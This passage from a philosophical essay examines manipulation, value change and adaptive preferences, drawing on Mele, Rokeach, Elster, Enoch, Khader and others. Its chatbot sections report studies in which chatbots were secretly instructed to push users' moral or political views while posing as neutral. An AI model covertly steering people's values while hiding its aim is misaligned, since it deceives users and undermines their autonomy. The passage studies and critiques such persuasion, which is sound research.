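Mele also imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult, with a full set of beliefs, desires and values. She can give up any of them if she wants to. If a value is a person's own only when it has the right kind of history, none of Athena's values are her own, even though she may understand and defend them better than most people do theirs.

This is a problem for theories that require a particular history. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for example, think that people are responsible only if evidence has led them to see themselves as agents and as fair targets for reactions such as gratitude and resentment. If that evidence has to include the results of a person's own past actions, nobody could be responsible for a first action. Mele avoids the problem because his condition excludes only people with a certain kind of history, and Athena has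 no history. He does not claim that she would be responsible, or even that she is possible. On Donald Davidson's theory of meaning, a being that appeared in this way would have no thoughts.

Christman's 2009 conditions give a less certain result. If Athena learned that magic had produced her values and was not troubled by it, she would probably meet them.

Athena also clarifies what Mele's condition protects. If an instant copy of the kind woman were made after she received the killer's values, the two would have the same thoughts and commit the same crime. Mele's condition would excuse the woman but not the copy, because only the woman previously had a character of her own that would have prevented the crime. That seems a good reason to blame her less, but a weaker reason to say that the values are not hers, since the copy holds the same values in the same way and has no others that could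 be more truly her own. The manipulation stories therefore make a better case that history affects blame than that it affects ownership.

### Manipulating people towards better values

Manipulation could also improve a child's values. In Mele's example, manipulators give Mike, a little rascal, Mickey's nice values overnight, and the next day Mike is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly inclined to give Mike no moral credit for this kindness, but the playmate is still better off.

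The same could happen to a society. Suppose that in 1790 a campaigner had forged a prophecy that slaveholders would die within a year, and frightened planters had come to loathe slavery and freed everyone they held. A society without slavery is morally better, so this would be moral progress, but it would not be moral learning, because the prophecy gave the planters no reason to think slavery wrong. The progress might not last, because once the year had passed and the planters were still alive, some might want their slaves back. Others might by then have listened to the people they had freed and learned real reasons to oppose slavery.

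Most people would forgive the campaigner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in which Tonya has hidden a bomb and Irving manipulates her into revealing where it is. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong whatever the consequences, which would mean Irving should let the bomb explode. Many think manipulation is wrong to some extent, but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. A rival view is that manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and that when the presumption fails, as with a bluff in a game, nothing is wrong with it.

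We can choose between these views in a particular case by asking whether it would have been better to get the same result honestly. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He probably did the right thing overall. But it would have been better to help her without manipulation, which suggests that he still wronged her a little.

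It is hard to say what that wrong is. Irving did not harm Tonya, and he helped her carry out her own decision. Massimo Renzo argues that Irving used her capacity to make decisions as a tool for a goal he had set, even though the goal was her good. Sarah Buss doubts that the wrong has much to do with autonomy, since people who fall for manipulation still make their own choices. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right.

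*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds the practical reason that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders who try to make choices for them. This counts against Irving if he has misjudged Tonya's relationship. It hardly counts against the campaigner, because the planters were making choices about other people's lives. But someone could just as easily have forged a prophecy to defend slavery. Someone who relies on such methods doesn't have to show anyone good reasons, so they lose one chance to find out they are wrong.

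### What the accounts imply about Ben

The accounts depend on different facts about Ben's year:

| Account | What it depends on | Result for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether he knew how and why someone had chosen the stories | Manipulation if he did not know and could not easily have found out |
| Trickery | Whether the stories made his fear excessive or his attention lopsided | Manipulation if they did, even without a false belief |
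| Pressure | Whether anyone made it costly for him to prefer the city | No manipulation of this kind |
| Klenk's negligence | Whether the person choosing cared if the stories gave him good reasons | Manipulation if they cared only about profit |
| Frankfurt | Whether he now wholeheartedly stands behind his new weights | His own if he does |
| Mele | Whether the change was sudden and radical, and his old values ruled out wanting the town | The condition does not apply |
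| Christman, 1991 | Whether he would have resisted if he had watched the change happening | Not shown to be autonomous if he would have |
| Christman, 2009 | Whether he would be alienated from his new weights after learning how he got them | Autonomous if he would not, and he meets the other conditions |
| Cyr | How much control he had over the change | Responsible for moving, but perhaps less than Ana |

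The trickery account is the most informative about how the stories worked. Ben still gives the city a 5 for safety, so the stories did not work by misleading him about how dangerous it is. If they tricked him, it was by keeping crime constantly on his mind or making him more afraid than the facts justified.

Mele's condition does not apply because Ben always cared somewhat about safety, and his values changed over a year. Each story may have affected him about as much as the subliminal message affected Carl. If so, no single story gave him much of an excuse, but together they more than doubled the weight he gives to safety. An account based on sudden replacement does not cover gradual changes like this. Cyr's compromise can cover them, because Ben may have lost a little control with every story, but we would still have to work out how much of the year's change was up to him.

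## Experiments that set out to change people's values

Ben's case is hard to judge partly because nobody knows what he would have valued without the crime stories. Experimenters can use a control group as a baseline, and they know exactly what influence they applied. A good experiment can therefore show that an influence changed people, but it can't by itself show whether they learned anything.

### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

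Psychologists in the 1960s usually tried to change people's attitudes by getting them to act against those attitudes, or by showing them that people who mattered to them disagreed. Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, instead tried to make people aware of inconsistencies already in their values. He expected this to make them dissatisfied with themselves, which would lead to lasting change. He focused on values because he thought a few dozen of them determine a person's thousands of attitudes.

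In the best-known version, students ranked 18 values, including freedom and equality, in order of importance. They then saw how other students had ranked them, and how the rankings of freedom and equality varied with views on civil rights:

| Position on civil rights | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, and had taken part | 6 | 5 |
| Sympathetic, but had not taken part | 1 | 11 |
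| Not sympathetic | 2 | 17 |

The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights cared about their own freedom but not about other people's, while supporters wanted freedom for others too. A student who sympathised with civil rights but had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh could conclude that they, like the opponents, cared only about their own freedom.

Students who went through this procedure ranked both values higher afterwards and became more favourable to civil rights. The changes were still detectable up to 17 months later. When students later received a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, those who had seen the message were more likely than the controls to respond favourably. This behaviour matters because students can easily change a ranking without meaning it. Rankings are also relative, so a student could move equality up the list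 by caring less about something else.

McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, tested which parts of the procedure were necessary. McLellan worked with Rokeach, so this was not an independent replication. First, 300 students ranked their values. Three weeks later, each went through one of four versions of the procedure or a control session, and four weeks after that they ranked the values again. One version included the student's own rankings, the rankings of other students and the experimenter's interpretation. Each of the other three left out one of these.

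When students did not see the other students' rankings, or did not get the interpretation, their rankings of freedom and equality did not change significantly. The results fitted McLellan's prediction that students did not need to see their own rankings, since they already knew what they cared about. McLellan also took the lack of significant change in these two conditions as evidence that suggestion alone does not easily produce even the appearance of a change.

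The result suggests that Rokeach's method also needs information about other people, which weakens the contrast he drew with the older method of telling people that others disagree. McLellan thought this information helped students check what their own preferences meant. It could also have made them want to fit in or avoid looking selfish.

If the students discovered a real inconsistency, their change resembles Ana's when she noticed that she objected to a curfew but not to the fear that kept her neighbours indoors. But the commentary's argument was weak. Someone can rank freedom first because they want everyone to be free, and rank equality low because they take it to mean equal incomes. Such a student had no inconsistency to correct, and they learned nothing if the commentary shamed them into ranking equality higher. Other students may have been ignoring people who lacked the freedom they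 enjoyed themselves. The average change in rankings does not show how many students were of each kind.

The experiment is also open to an ethical objection, which would apply even if the argument had been sound. The experimenter chose which inconsistency to expose and made one way of resolving it look much better than the other. Agreeing to take part in a study of values is not the same as agreeing to have one's values changed, especially if the change may last more than a year. McLellan mentions the ethics only briefly, suggesting that where changing people's attitudes is "ethical and desirable", changing the underlying values may work better, but leaves open who decides when it is desirable.

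A defender of the method could reply that teachers point out inconsistencies all the time, and that Rokeach's theory limits the danger. If people change because they are dissatisfied with themselves, the method should work only when the new ranking fits their self-image better. It would then be hard to use the method to make students who think of themselves as fair-minded care less about equality. But this protects people only to the extent that their self-image is good. A student who took pride in being tough might respond just as well to a message that equality is for the weak.

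### A chatbot that argues towards the middle

A chatbot can adapt its arguments to each person, unlike Rokeach's commentary, which was the same for everyone. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight short cases from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one case, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each case, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. The chatbot discussed four of the cases and tried to shift the ratings, but for the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases again.

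The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and picked a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. Only 26 of the 47 had given any of their discussed cases a rating below 5, so the results for strictness come from them:

| Cases | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency | The same 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
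| Not discussed | The same 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Pushed towards leniency | All 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

Whether it argued for a higher or a lower rating, the chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where their ratings might have gone anyway. People's moral judgments vary from day to day without any outside influence. Someone who gives a case an 8 may be in an unusually severe mood, and will probably rate it somewhat lower next time. This is called *regression to the mean*. The average rating for the cases that were not discussed stayed steady, but that does not rule out regression to the mean, because high ratings could have fallen while low ones rose.

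Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the undiscussed cases into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly during the session, while the discussed cases did, so regression is unlikely to explain the immediate effect. By the follow-up, however, the undiscussed cases that started above 5 had also fallen significantly. The discussed cases had stayed roughly where they were after the conversation. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but these results also mean that the undiscussed cases were catching up. They tested the change during the session and the change afterwards separately, but the important comparison is over the whole two weeks.

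Another analysis by Teng and colleagues did find a larger shift at follow-up for discussed cases than for undiscussed ones (p = 0.043). For cases the chatbot had discussed, they counted every move towards the middle of the scale as persuasion, but for the other cases they let rises and falls cancel out. Regression to the mean would therefore make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was. The study gives fairly good evidence of an immediate effect and much weaker evidence of a lasting one. Teng and colleagues also say the effect grew over the two weeks, but ratings just after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly.

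The chatbot's attempt to persuade may not have caused even the immediate effect. The control conversations were about pets and similar topics, so those participants did not spend five minutes thinking about the case. Anyone who talks through a case may notice complications and give a less extreme rating. A better control would be a chatbot that discusses the same case without favouring a direction. Alternatively, the researchers could choose the direction at random for every case, so that some people with high ratings hear arguments for an even higher rating.

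Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that they were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, because we can like someone and find them convincing while knowing that they are trying to change our minds. With 53 people, the lack of a significant difference also does not show that the ratings were equal. Asking participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds, and in which direction, would have been more informative.

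The chatbot's instructions contain elements of both teaching and manipulation. They required it to be respectful, admit uncertainty and aim for a rating that was "more justified and more reflective". To raise a rating, it was to bring up considerations such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. To lower one, it was to bring up considerations such as pressure on the wrongdoer and whether the damage could be undone. These are all relevant to how wrong an act is. But the chatbot also had to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. It chose its considerations based on the participant's rating, so two people who rated the manager 4 and 6 would have been given opposite selections.

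A participant could still have learned something from such a conversation if they had overlooked a consideration and gave it the right weight once they heard it. But the chatbot could not tell whether the participant's original rating was already right. If it was, an honest-sounding selection of true points would have made the rating worse. The transcripts could help separate these cases by showing what each person said before and after hearing a new consideration.

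It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. Someone who rates the manager more leniently may care about fairness as much as before but now imagine that the family was pressuring him, which would be a change of belief about the case. Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the chatbot's overall effect on those ratings was small and had disappeared two weeks later. A deep change in moral values would probably have affected both sets of ratings. However, Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment.

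### Covert and open persuasion

Five minutes in a laboratory may be a poor guide to what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks in which people got used to the service, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

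- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the topic came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without these instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

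The open conversation had a far larger effect:

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (95 percent interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

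The difference of one percentage point is not distinguishable from zero, but the small shift on the three-question scale was statistically significant by the one-sided test the researchers had planned.

One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, mentioning it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the covert group had not heard about it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics for everyone. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. Rarity explains only part of the difference, however. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people the covert arguments reached was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open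 one.

The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards and dropped a planned follow-up, so some of the 21 points may have faded within days. An earlier test with the same people suggests that part of the effect would have lasted. In that test, participants had to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favourably. Their views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

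These figures all measure opinions about a policy, which people can change without changing their values. If a woman supports a basic income only as a way to end hunger, her support is a derived preference, and the chatbot could end it by persuading her that the policy would not work. One of the three questions, whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on, comes closer to a value, but people could still answer it by thinking about costs and incentives. We therefore cannot tell from the 21 points whether a conversation can change what people fundamentally care about, or from the single point whether months of covert influence can.

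The covert arguments fit the definition of manipulation as hidden influence better than the open ones do. Participants had agreed to a study that might include persuasive information, but they did not know the topic or when it would come. Some noticed anyway, and people in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. The open conversation was much more effective, so whether an influence is hidden is a poor guide to how much it changes people, whatever it implies about the ethics.

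Openness does not guarantee learning either. The open chatbot argued against basic income with people who supported it, and for it with people who opposed it. Supporters moved by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. Some people in each group may have learned of good points on the other side. But the chatbot argued against whatever view the person held, correct or not, so the fact that someone moved is no evidence that they moved towards a better view.

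### Sorting real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude, outside any experiment, during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model classified the rest according to written guides. In a test against human readers, over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one step of the human rating on a four-step scale.

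The study rates the risk of distorted value judgments separately from actual distortion. There is no risk if someone asks whether to leave a partner and the chatbot helps them work out what matters to them. The risk is moderate if a user is torn between art and engineering and the chatbot flatly tells them that their parents are right about engineering. It is severe if the user treats the chatbot's moral judgment as superior to their own across many parts of life. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had a severe risk of distorting value judgments. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were much riskier than average, and about 8 percent of them had a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's value judgments, beliefs or actions.

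To count as *actual* distortion, a conversation must meet two conditions:

1. The user took on a value or moral stance from the chatbot.
2. The user later expressed regret or discomfort about that value, or disowned it, because of the chatbot's influence.

The guide also lists signs of thoughtful, authentic change, which it counts as genuine moral learning. These signs include arguing back, feeling clarity or relief, and saying "I've decided", where a person under undue influence might say "you convinced me". If the evidence is unclear, the classifier must answer "unknown".

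The classifier found no actual distortion of value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations. That is not very reassuring, because a case would count only if a person adopted a value, came to regret it, and returned to the same conversation to say so and blame the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that people may express regret elsewhere, or realise only years later that their values changed.

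Under the guide for distorted beliefs, a conversation counts if the user says they have come to believe something false because of the chatbot, even if they express no regret. The classifier found this in 0.048 percent of conversations. A reader can often check whether a belief is false, but can't check a value in a comparable way without taking a position on which values are better. The study takes no such position, on the view that people must discover their values for themselves, so it relies on how the user later feels about the change.

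Those feelings can be wrong in both directions. The most successful manipulation leaves no regret, so the woman who joined a sect might report clarity and relief and insist that she had decided for herself. Someone who really learned something might disown it a week later because their friends laughed at them. The study also found that people gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, so immediate ratings are not a reliable warning either. People rated conversations with actual distortion of value judgments or actions lower than average, but this is to be expected because the classifier identifies those conversations partly by regret.

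Suppose Ben had heard his crime stories from a chatbot. If he argued with it a little and then said he had decided safety mattered more, the guide would suggest moral learning. If a friend then showed him how the chatbot had picked the stories, and he complained to it that it had talked him into caring about the wrong things, the same conversation would count as distortion. The classification would depend on whether he had a friend who knew how the chatbot worked, even though the stories and their effect on him were the same.

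## Adaptation to limited options

The experiments and persuasive chatbots were meant to change people's minds. But the government that forbade Carla to move freely may not have cared what she wanted, as long as she stayed where she was, and she stopped wanting to move anyway.

### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable against utilitarianism in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so it seems wrong to justify keeping them from him on the grounds that he doesn't want them. Yet if all that matters is satisfying people's wants, keeping them from him does no harm.

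In Elster's account, nobody decides to adapt in this way. Wanting things that are out of reach is unpleasant, and something like a drive to escape the tension weakens the want without the person noticing. The fox in the fable also comes to believe that the grapes are sour. Carla is more like a fox who knows they are sweet but no longer cares for sweet things.

People can also come to want what they have by deliberately reshaping their desires, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. Elster calls this *character planning*. He thinks people who do this usually learn to value what they have, while people who adapt devalue what they can't have and often go too far. In a mediocre marriage, a man engaged in character planning might learn to appreciate his wife's good points, while a man who adapts might find himself dwelling on the faults of the women who turned him down.

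Learning can look like adaptation too. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a farm worker who is reluctant to move to the city may later stop disliking it. Suppose he moves and comes to prefer the city. Elster suggests asking what would happen if he went back. If he had learned what city life is like, he should still prefer it, but if he had only got used to his surroundings, he would probably come to prefer the countryside again. Elster admits that this is a rough guide, because an addiction can also be irreversible even though the person has learned nothing.

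When people commit themselves in advance, they limit their options because of a preference they already have. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Carla's preference formed only after her options were limited. The first case can turn into the second, though, since after years of marriage a couple may want to stay together only because leaving is so hard.

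### Would the preference survive more options?

One of the two checks Elster proposes is whether the person is free to do otherwise and knows it. If Carla knew she could leave and still wanted to stay, necessity could not be shaping that want.

The other check compares a person's rankings under two sets of options, S₁ and S₂. Let P₁ and P₂ stand for strict preference under each. Elster tentatively suggests that if the preferences are autonomous, there should be no pair of options x and y for which

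x P₁ y and y P₂ x

Someone who loses options may stop caring about the differences between them, but shouldn't reverse a ranking. In Elster's invented example, a free man prefers being a civilian to being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner to being a guard. Inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard to both. Carla also fails this check, because her ranking of the city and the town reversed once the law kept her in the town.

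Both checks can go wrong. Carla would pass the first if the government repealed the law tomorrow and she had no wish to leave. But a want can outlast the conditions that produced it, and someone who has spent thirty years learning not to want something may not start wanting it again in a week. The second check can miss adaptation, because a fox who goes from loving grapes to not caring about them hasn't reversed a preference. It can also wrongly count learning as adaptation, since Carla might have discovered a kind of neighbourly life in the town that she had never noticed while she was free to move around. Elster concedes that telling adaptation from character planning generally requires looking at how the want formed.

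### Contentment as a measure of welfare

Elster's larger target is the idea that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British, supposing that it raised their hopes faster than their incomes. These invented scores fit his assumptions:

| | Before industry | Industry | Industry with more widely shared benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
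| Satisfaction by the old wants | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Satisfaction by the new wants | 3 | 6 | 7 |

In Elster's example, people's satisfaction falls from 8 to 6 when industry arrives. They would hate to go back, but they want more than they have. Anyone who adds up satisfaction must conclude that it would have been better to leave them as they were. Elster rejects this conclusion because people who have stopped adapting to poverty have gained some autonomy, even if they are more frustrated. He compares leaving them content with poverty to treating social problems with tranquillisers. A utilitarian could reply that much of the frustration came from unrealistic hopes, which need not count, and Elster admits he has no complete answer.

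In their introduction to the volume, Sen and Williams observe that people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage or the experience to desire freedom. When people's desires adapt to limited options, a measure of satisfied desire can fail to record what they have lost. Carla would have scored 6.4 by her old weights if she had lived in the city at the start, and she now scores 6.4 in the town by her new ones.

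The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about the problem in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*. She and Sen developed the *capability approach*, a way of assessing people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Carla isn't able to leave, whether or not she wants to, and someone using this approach can count that against her government.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that adaptation is a problem for measures of both happiness and satisfied desire. Happiness and desire can also adapt separately. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, cites research on people with permanent colostomy bags. They were happier than they had expected to be, and happier than patients with temporary bags, but they would still have preferred to live without one. A survey that measured only their happiness would miss this preference.

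The capability approach still requires someone to decide which abilities matter. If the choice is based on what people want, it again depends on desires that may have adapted to limited options, and LibreTexts notes that the approach sometimes reduces to satisfying desires. If experts decide, they may overrule people who know their own lives much better.

### Preferences that survive reflection

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks others have been too quick to condemn adaptation. People's preferences respond to their options and past choices all the time, and he argues that many of the resulting preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He relies on the person's own appraisal after reflection to identify which ones are.

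In one of Enoch's examples, a teenager wants above all to compose great music. She finds out that she lacks the talent but could be a decent philosopher, and comes to prefer philosophy. Enoch adds that her preference is adaptive only if she would now choose philosophy even if she had the talent to compose. Otherwise she has just taken her second choice, with her ranking unchanged. If her ranking did change, and she thinks it over and is glad, then on Bruckner's view she can get on with her life. That seems right, because she would gain very little from pining for a career she can't have.

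Enoch thinks there is still something irrational about such a change. She has learned nothing new about how good either career is. She changed because it was bad for her to keep wanting music, which is a reason to get rid of the desire but does not make music any less desirable. This is a little like believing something because someone has offered money for the belief. Enoch accepts that adapting may still be sensible.

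Reflection is less reassuring when adaptation has shaped the reflection too. Enoch describes a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to do this, approves of wanting it, and has no doubts. Enoch thinks her lack of doubt may be a sign of how deep the oppression goes. Bruckner acknowledges that not all reflection is adequate and that requiring full information would be too demanding, but this leaves open how much is enough.

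### Who gets called adapted

Many disabled people say that they are content with their bodies and would not choose to be otherwise. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes opposes explaining these preferences away as sour grapes. Her *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009) develops a view on which disability is in no way a sub-optimal feature, though it can be a harm in a restricted sense.

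If that view might be right, calling the preference adaptive begs the question. Nobody says that people who are content with good eyesight have merely adapted to it. People suspect adaptation only if they have already decided that a disabled life is worse, which is exactly what disabled people dispute, often with much better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* reports that the assumption that disabled lives are worse has contributed to denying life-saving treatment to disabled infants and to giving disabled lives less weight when setting healthcare priorities.

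But people also get used to mistreatment, and taking every report of contentment at face value could leave injustice in place. *Disability, rationality, and justice* argues that discussions of adaptive preferences conflate whether a preference is a good guide to what is best for the person with whether it is a good guide to what society owes them. A wheelchair user who has stopped minding that the library has no ramp may be entirely right about how well her life is going, but the library should still build one. Barnes and the capability theorists could probably agree on that.

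Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on global development, is concerned with both mistakes. In *Adaptive preferences and women's empowerment* (Khader, 2011), she treats adaptive preferences as those of deprived people that help to keep them deprived. She judges a preference by whether it is compatible with flourishing, so she can object to the woman's hunger without showing that the woman is irrational or incapable of choosing. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants public institutions to intervene in ways that draw on people's own deeply held desires to flourish, respect their culture and do not deny their autonomy.

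Khader has good reason to worry about that denial. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she quotes development writers who explain that girls in Vietnam miss school because they cannot "imagine expressing their own opinions". She thinks such claims are common in stories about women in the global South. They make it easy to overlook the simpler explanation that a girl can imagine other options but can't afford them. The hungry woman may likewise know that she would lose her place in the family if she refused. In that case she has chosen the least bad option, and an outsider who takes it away without offering a better one makes her life worse.

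Khader's difficulty is saying what flourishing involves without repeating the mistake about disability. Deliberating with the people concerned should help, since they can challenge the outsider's list, but the resulting list could still be wrong.

### When injustice causes the change

Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox's indifference to the grapes doesn't meet this condition, because nobody wronged him by growing them on a high vine. If he had been entitled to some grapes within his reach and someone had moved them away, his new indifference would be suspect. The more serious the injustice, and the larger its part in causing the preference, the less autonomous the preference is.

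The phrase "in the appropriate way" is meant to exclude accidents. A kidnapper might hold a man for years in a room with a piano, and the man might come to love playing and still love it after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice, and he would not have taken up the piano without it, but Enoch sees nothing wrong with his love of the piano. Enoch also allows that people can later make a suspect preference their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and then endorsing it.

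*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) offers a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't defeat the police and the street gangs alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to love working with them, and would now choose to win with them even if he could win by himself. Oppression removed the option he used to prefer, and his preference changed as a result. Yet it is hard to believe this makes his commitment to his allies any less his own.

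Enoch could answer that the injustice only brought the man into contact with something worth valuing, as the kidnapping did with the piano. That answer is probably right, but it depends heavily on "the appropriate way", which Enoch admits he cannot fully explain. It also suggests that what matters is whether the man found a good reason to change, and that injustice is a warning sign that he might not have.

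If a preference fails Enoch's condition, that alone does not entitle others to override it. Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word on one's own life. Even if the hungry woman is not living by her own deep commitments, she may still have a strong claim to the last word on her life.

### A bias towards the present

In a 2001 lecture, *Welfare Economics bei endogenen Präferenzen*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asked how anyone can speak of progress when the standard used to judge it changes along with what is being judged. He answered that they can if people's preferences are adaptive. He uses the term more widely than Elster does, because he doesn't require people's options to be few or bad. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), people have adaptive preferences if they value their actual state more highly than they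 would value it from some other state.

An *improvement sequence* is a series of changes, each of which the person prefers given the preferences they have at that step. Such a sequence could run in a circle. Elster, drawing on earlier work by von Weizsäcker, gives the example of someone who always craves whatever they have least of. Suppose they have 4 units of food and 12 of fuel. They are short of food, so they accept 6 of food and 4 of fuel. Now they are short of fuel, so they accept 2 of food and 6 of fuel. After two "improvements", they have half as much of everything. They would then accept their original goods back, and the sequence could start again.

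A bias towards the present prevents this. Suppose a woman's underlying score for a place is its freedom plus its safety. From wherever she lives, she deducts a tenth of the squared distance between a place and her present home, counting the differences in freedom and in safety. The town offers 5 and 7, a suburb 6 and 6.25, and a village 7 and 5.5. The deduction for going from town to village is therefore 0.1 × (2² + 1.5²) = 0.625. She rates the places as follows:

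| Where she lives | Town | Suburb | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 12.00 | 12.09 | 11.88 |
| Suburb | 11.84 | 12.25 | 12.34 |
| Village | 11.38 | 12.09 | 12.50 |

She would refuse to move directly from the town to the village, but she would move to the suburb and then from there to the village. She would never agree to go back, because she accepts only moves that raise the underlying score by more than the deduction.

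*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) proves a general result about preferences that satisfy continuity, non-satiation (people always want more of something) and a technical condition called regularity. If such preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence is circular. Conversely, if no improvement sequence is circular, there is a fixed function V for which V(y) > V(x) means that the person can get from x to y by an improvement sequence, and it follows that the preferences are adaptive. In the example, V is the underlying score.

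This lets economists compare welfare even though people's wants keep changing. They can call the village better for the woman than the town because she can get there by steps she approves of, and no such steps lead back to the town. It also explains why her contentment in the town is weak evidence that the town is better for her. While she lives there, she rates it above the village only because of the bias.

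The theorem doesn't show that she ends up somewhere good. If she counted safety double, the town would have an underlying score of 19 and the village 18. The approved steps would then lead into the town and never out, and the theorem would still hold. V summarises what a person's preferences lead to, even if years of fear produced those preferences.

Von Weizsäcker also argues, in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), that institutions need adaptive preferences to be stable and legitimate. His claim about stability is plausible, but Carla's government is stable too. Elster, drawing on the historian Paul Veyne, observes that subjects often come to glorify their rulers because resentment is hard to live with. This benefits the rulers but hardly makes them legitimate.

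### What to ask about Carla

Elster would ask whether Carla deliberately tried to want less or came to want less without intending to, and whether her old wish would return if the law changed. Bruckner would ask whether she stands by her new preference after thinking about it. Enoch would ask whether the law violated her rights and whether that violation changed what she wants. Her story suggests that both are true, unless confinement merely introduced her to something worth valuing, as Pettigrew's activist found with his allies.

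Sen and Nussbaum would ask where Carla can go. Khader would ask whether her new preference keeps her from things she needs, such as a doctor or a better job. Khader would also check whether Carla's wants had really changed, since she may just be avoiding trouble with the police. Barnes's work prompts the rest of us to ask why we are so sure that a life in one place is worse, since plenty of people never leave their home town and miss nothing. Von Weizsäcker would look at which changes Carla would accept one at a time, perhaps a day trip first and then a month away.

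Suppose the government repeals the law, and Carla thinks hard about whether to leave and decides to stay. Bruckner would not object, and Elster's first check would no longer count against her. Enoch might accept that she had made the preference her own, if she understood how the law had shaped it. Sen and Nussbaum would say that she was better off than before because she could now leave, even if she never did.

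## Change after trauma

What Carla wanted changed over the years that a law kept her in the gated town, while what Dev wanted changed in the few minutes it took a stranger to assault him. In the original example, Dev still gives the city a 5 for safety after the assault, and only his weights are different. It is harder to tell what changed in real victims of violence, because an attack can affect a person in several ways that lead to the same choices.

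### Four changes that look alike

Imagine four versions of Dev, who now all pick the town:

| What the assault changed | Why he picks the town | What might bring back his old choice |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about danger | He thinks assaults are more common than he used to | Reliable crime figures |
| Mood and attention | The question reminds him of the assault, and for an hour he can think of little else | Asking him again on a calm day |
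| Capacity to choose | He sleeps so badly that he can't compare the two places, and picks the one with a wall | Rest, treatment or time |
| Fundamental preferences | He is informed, calm and thinking clearly, and he cares more about safety than before | None of these |

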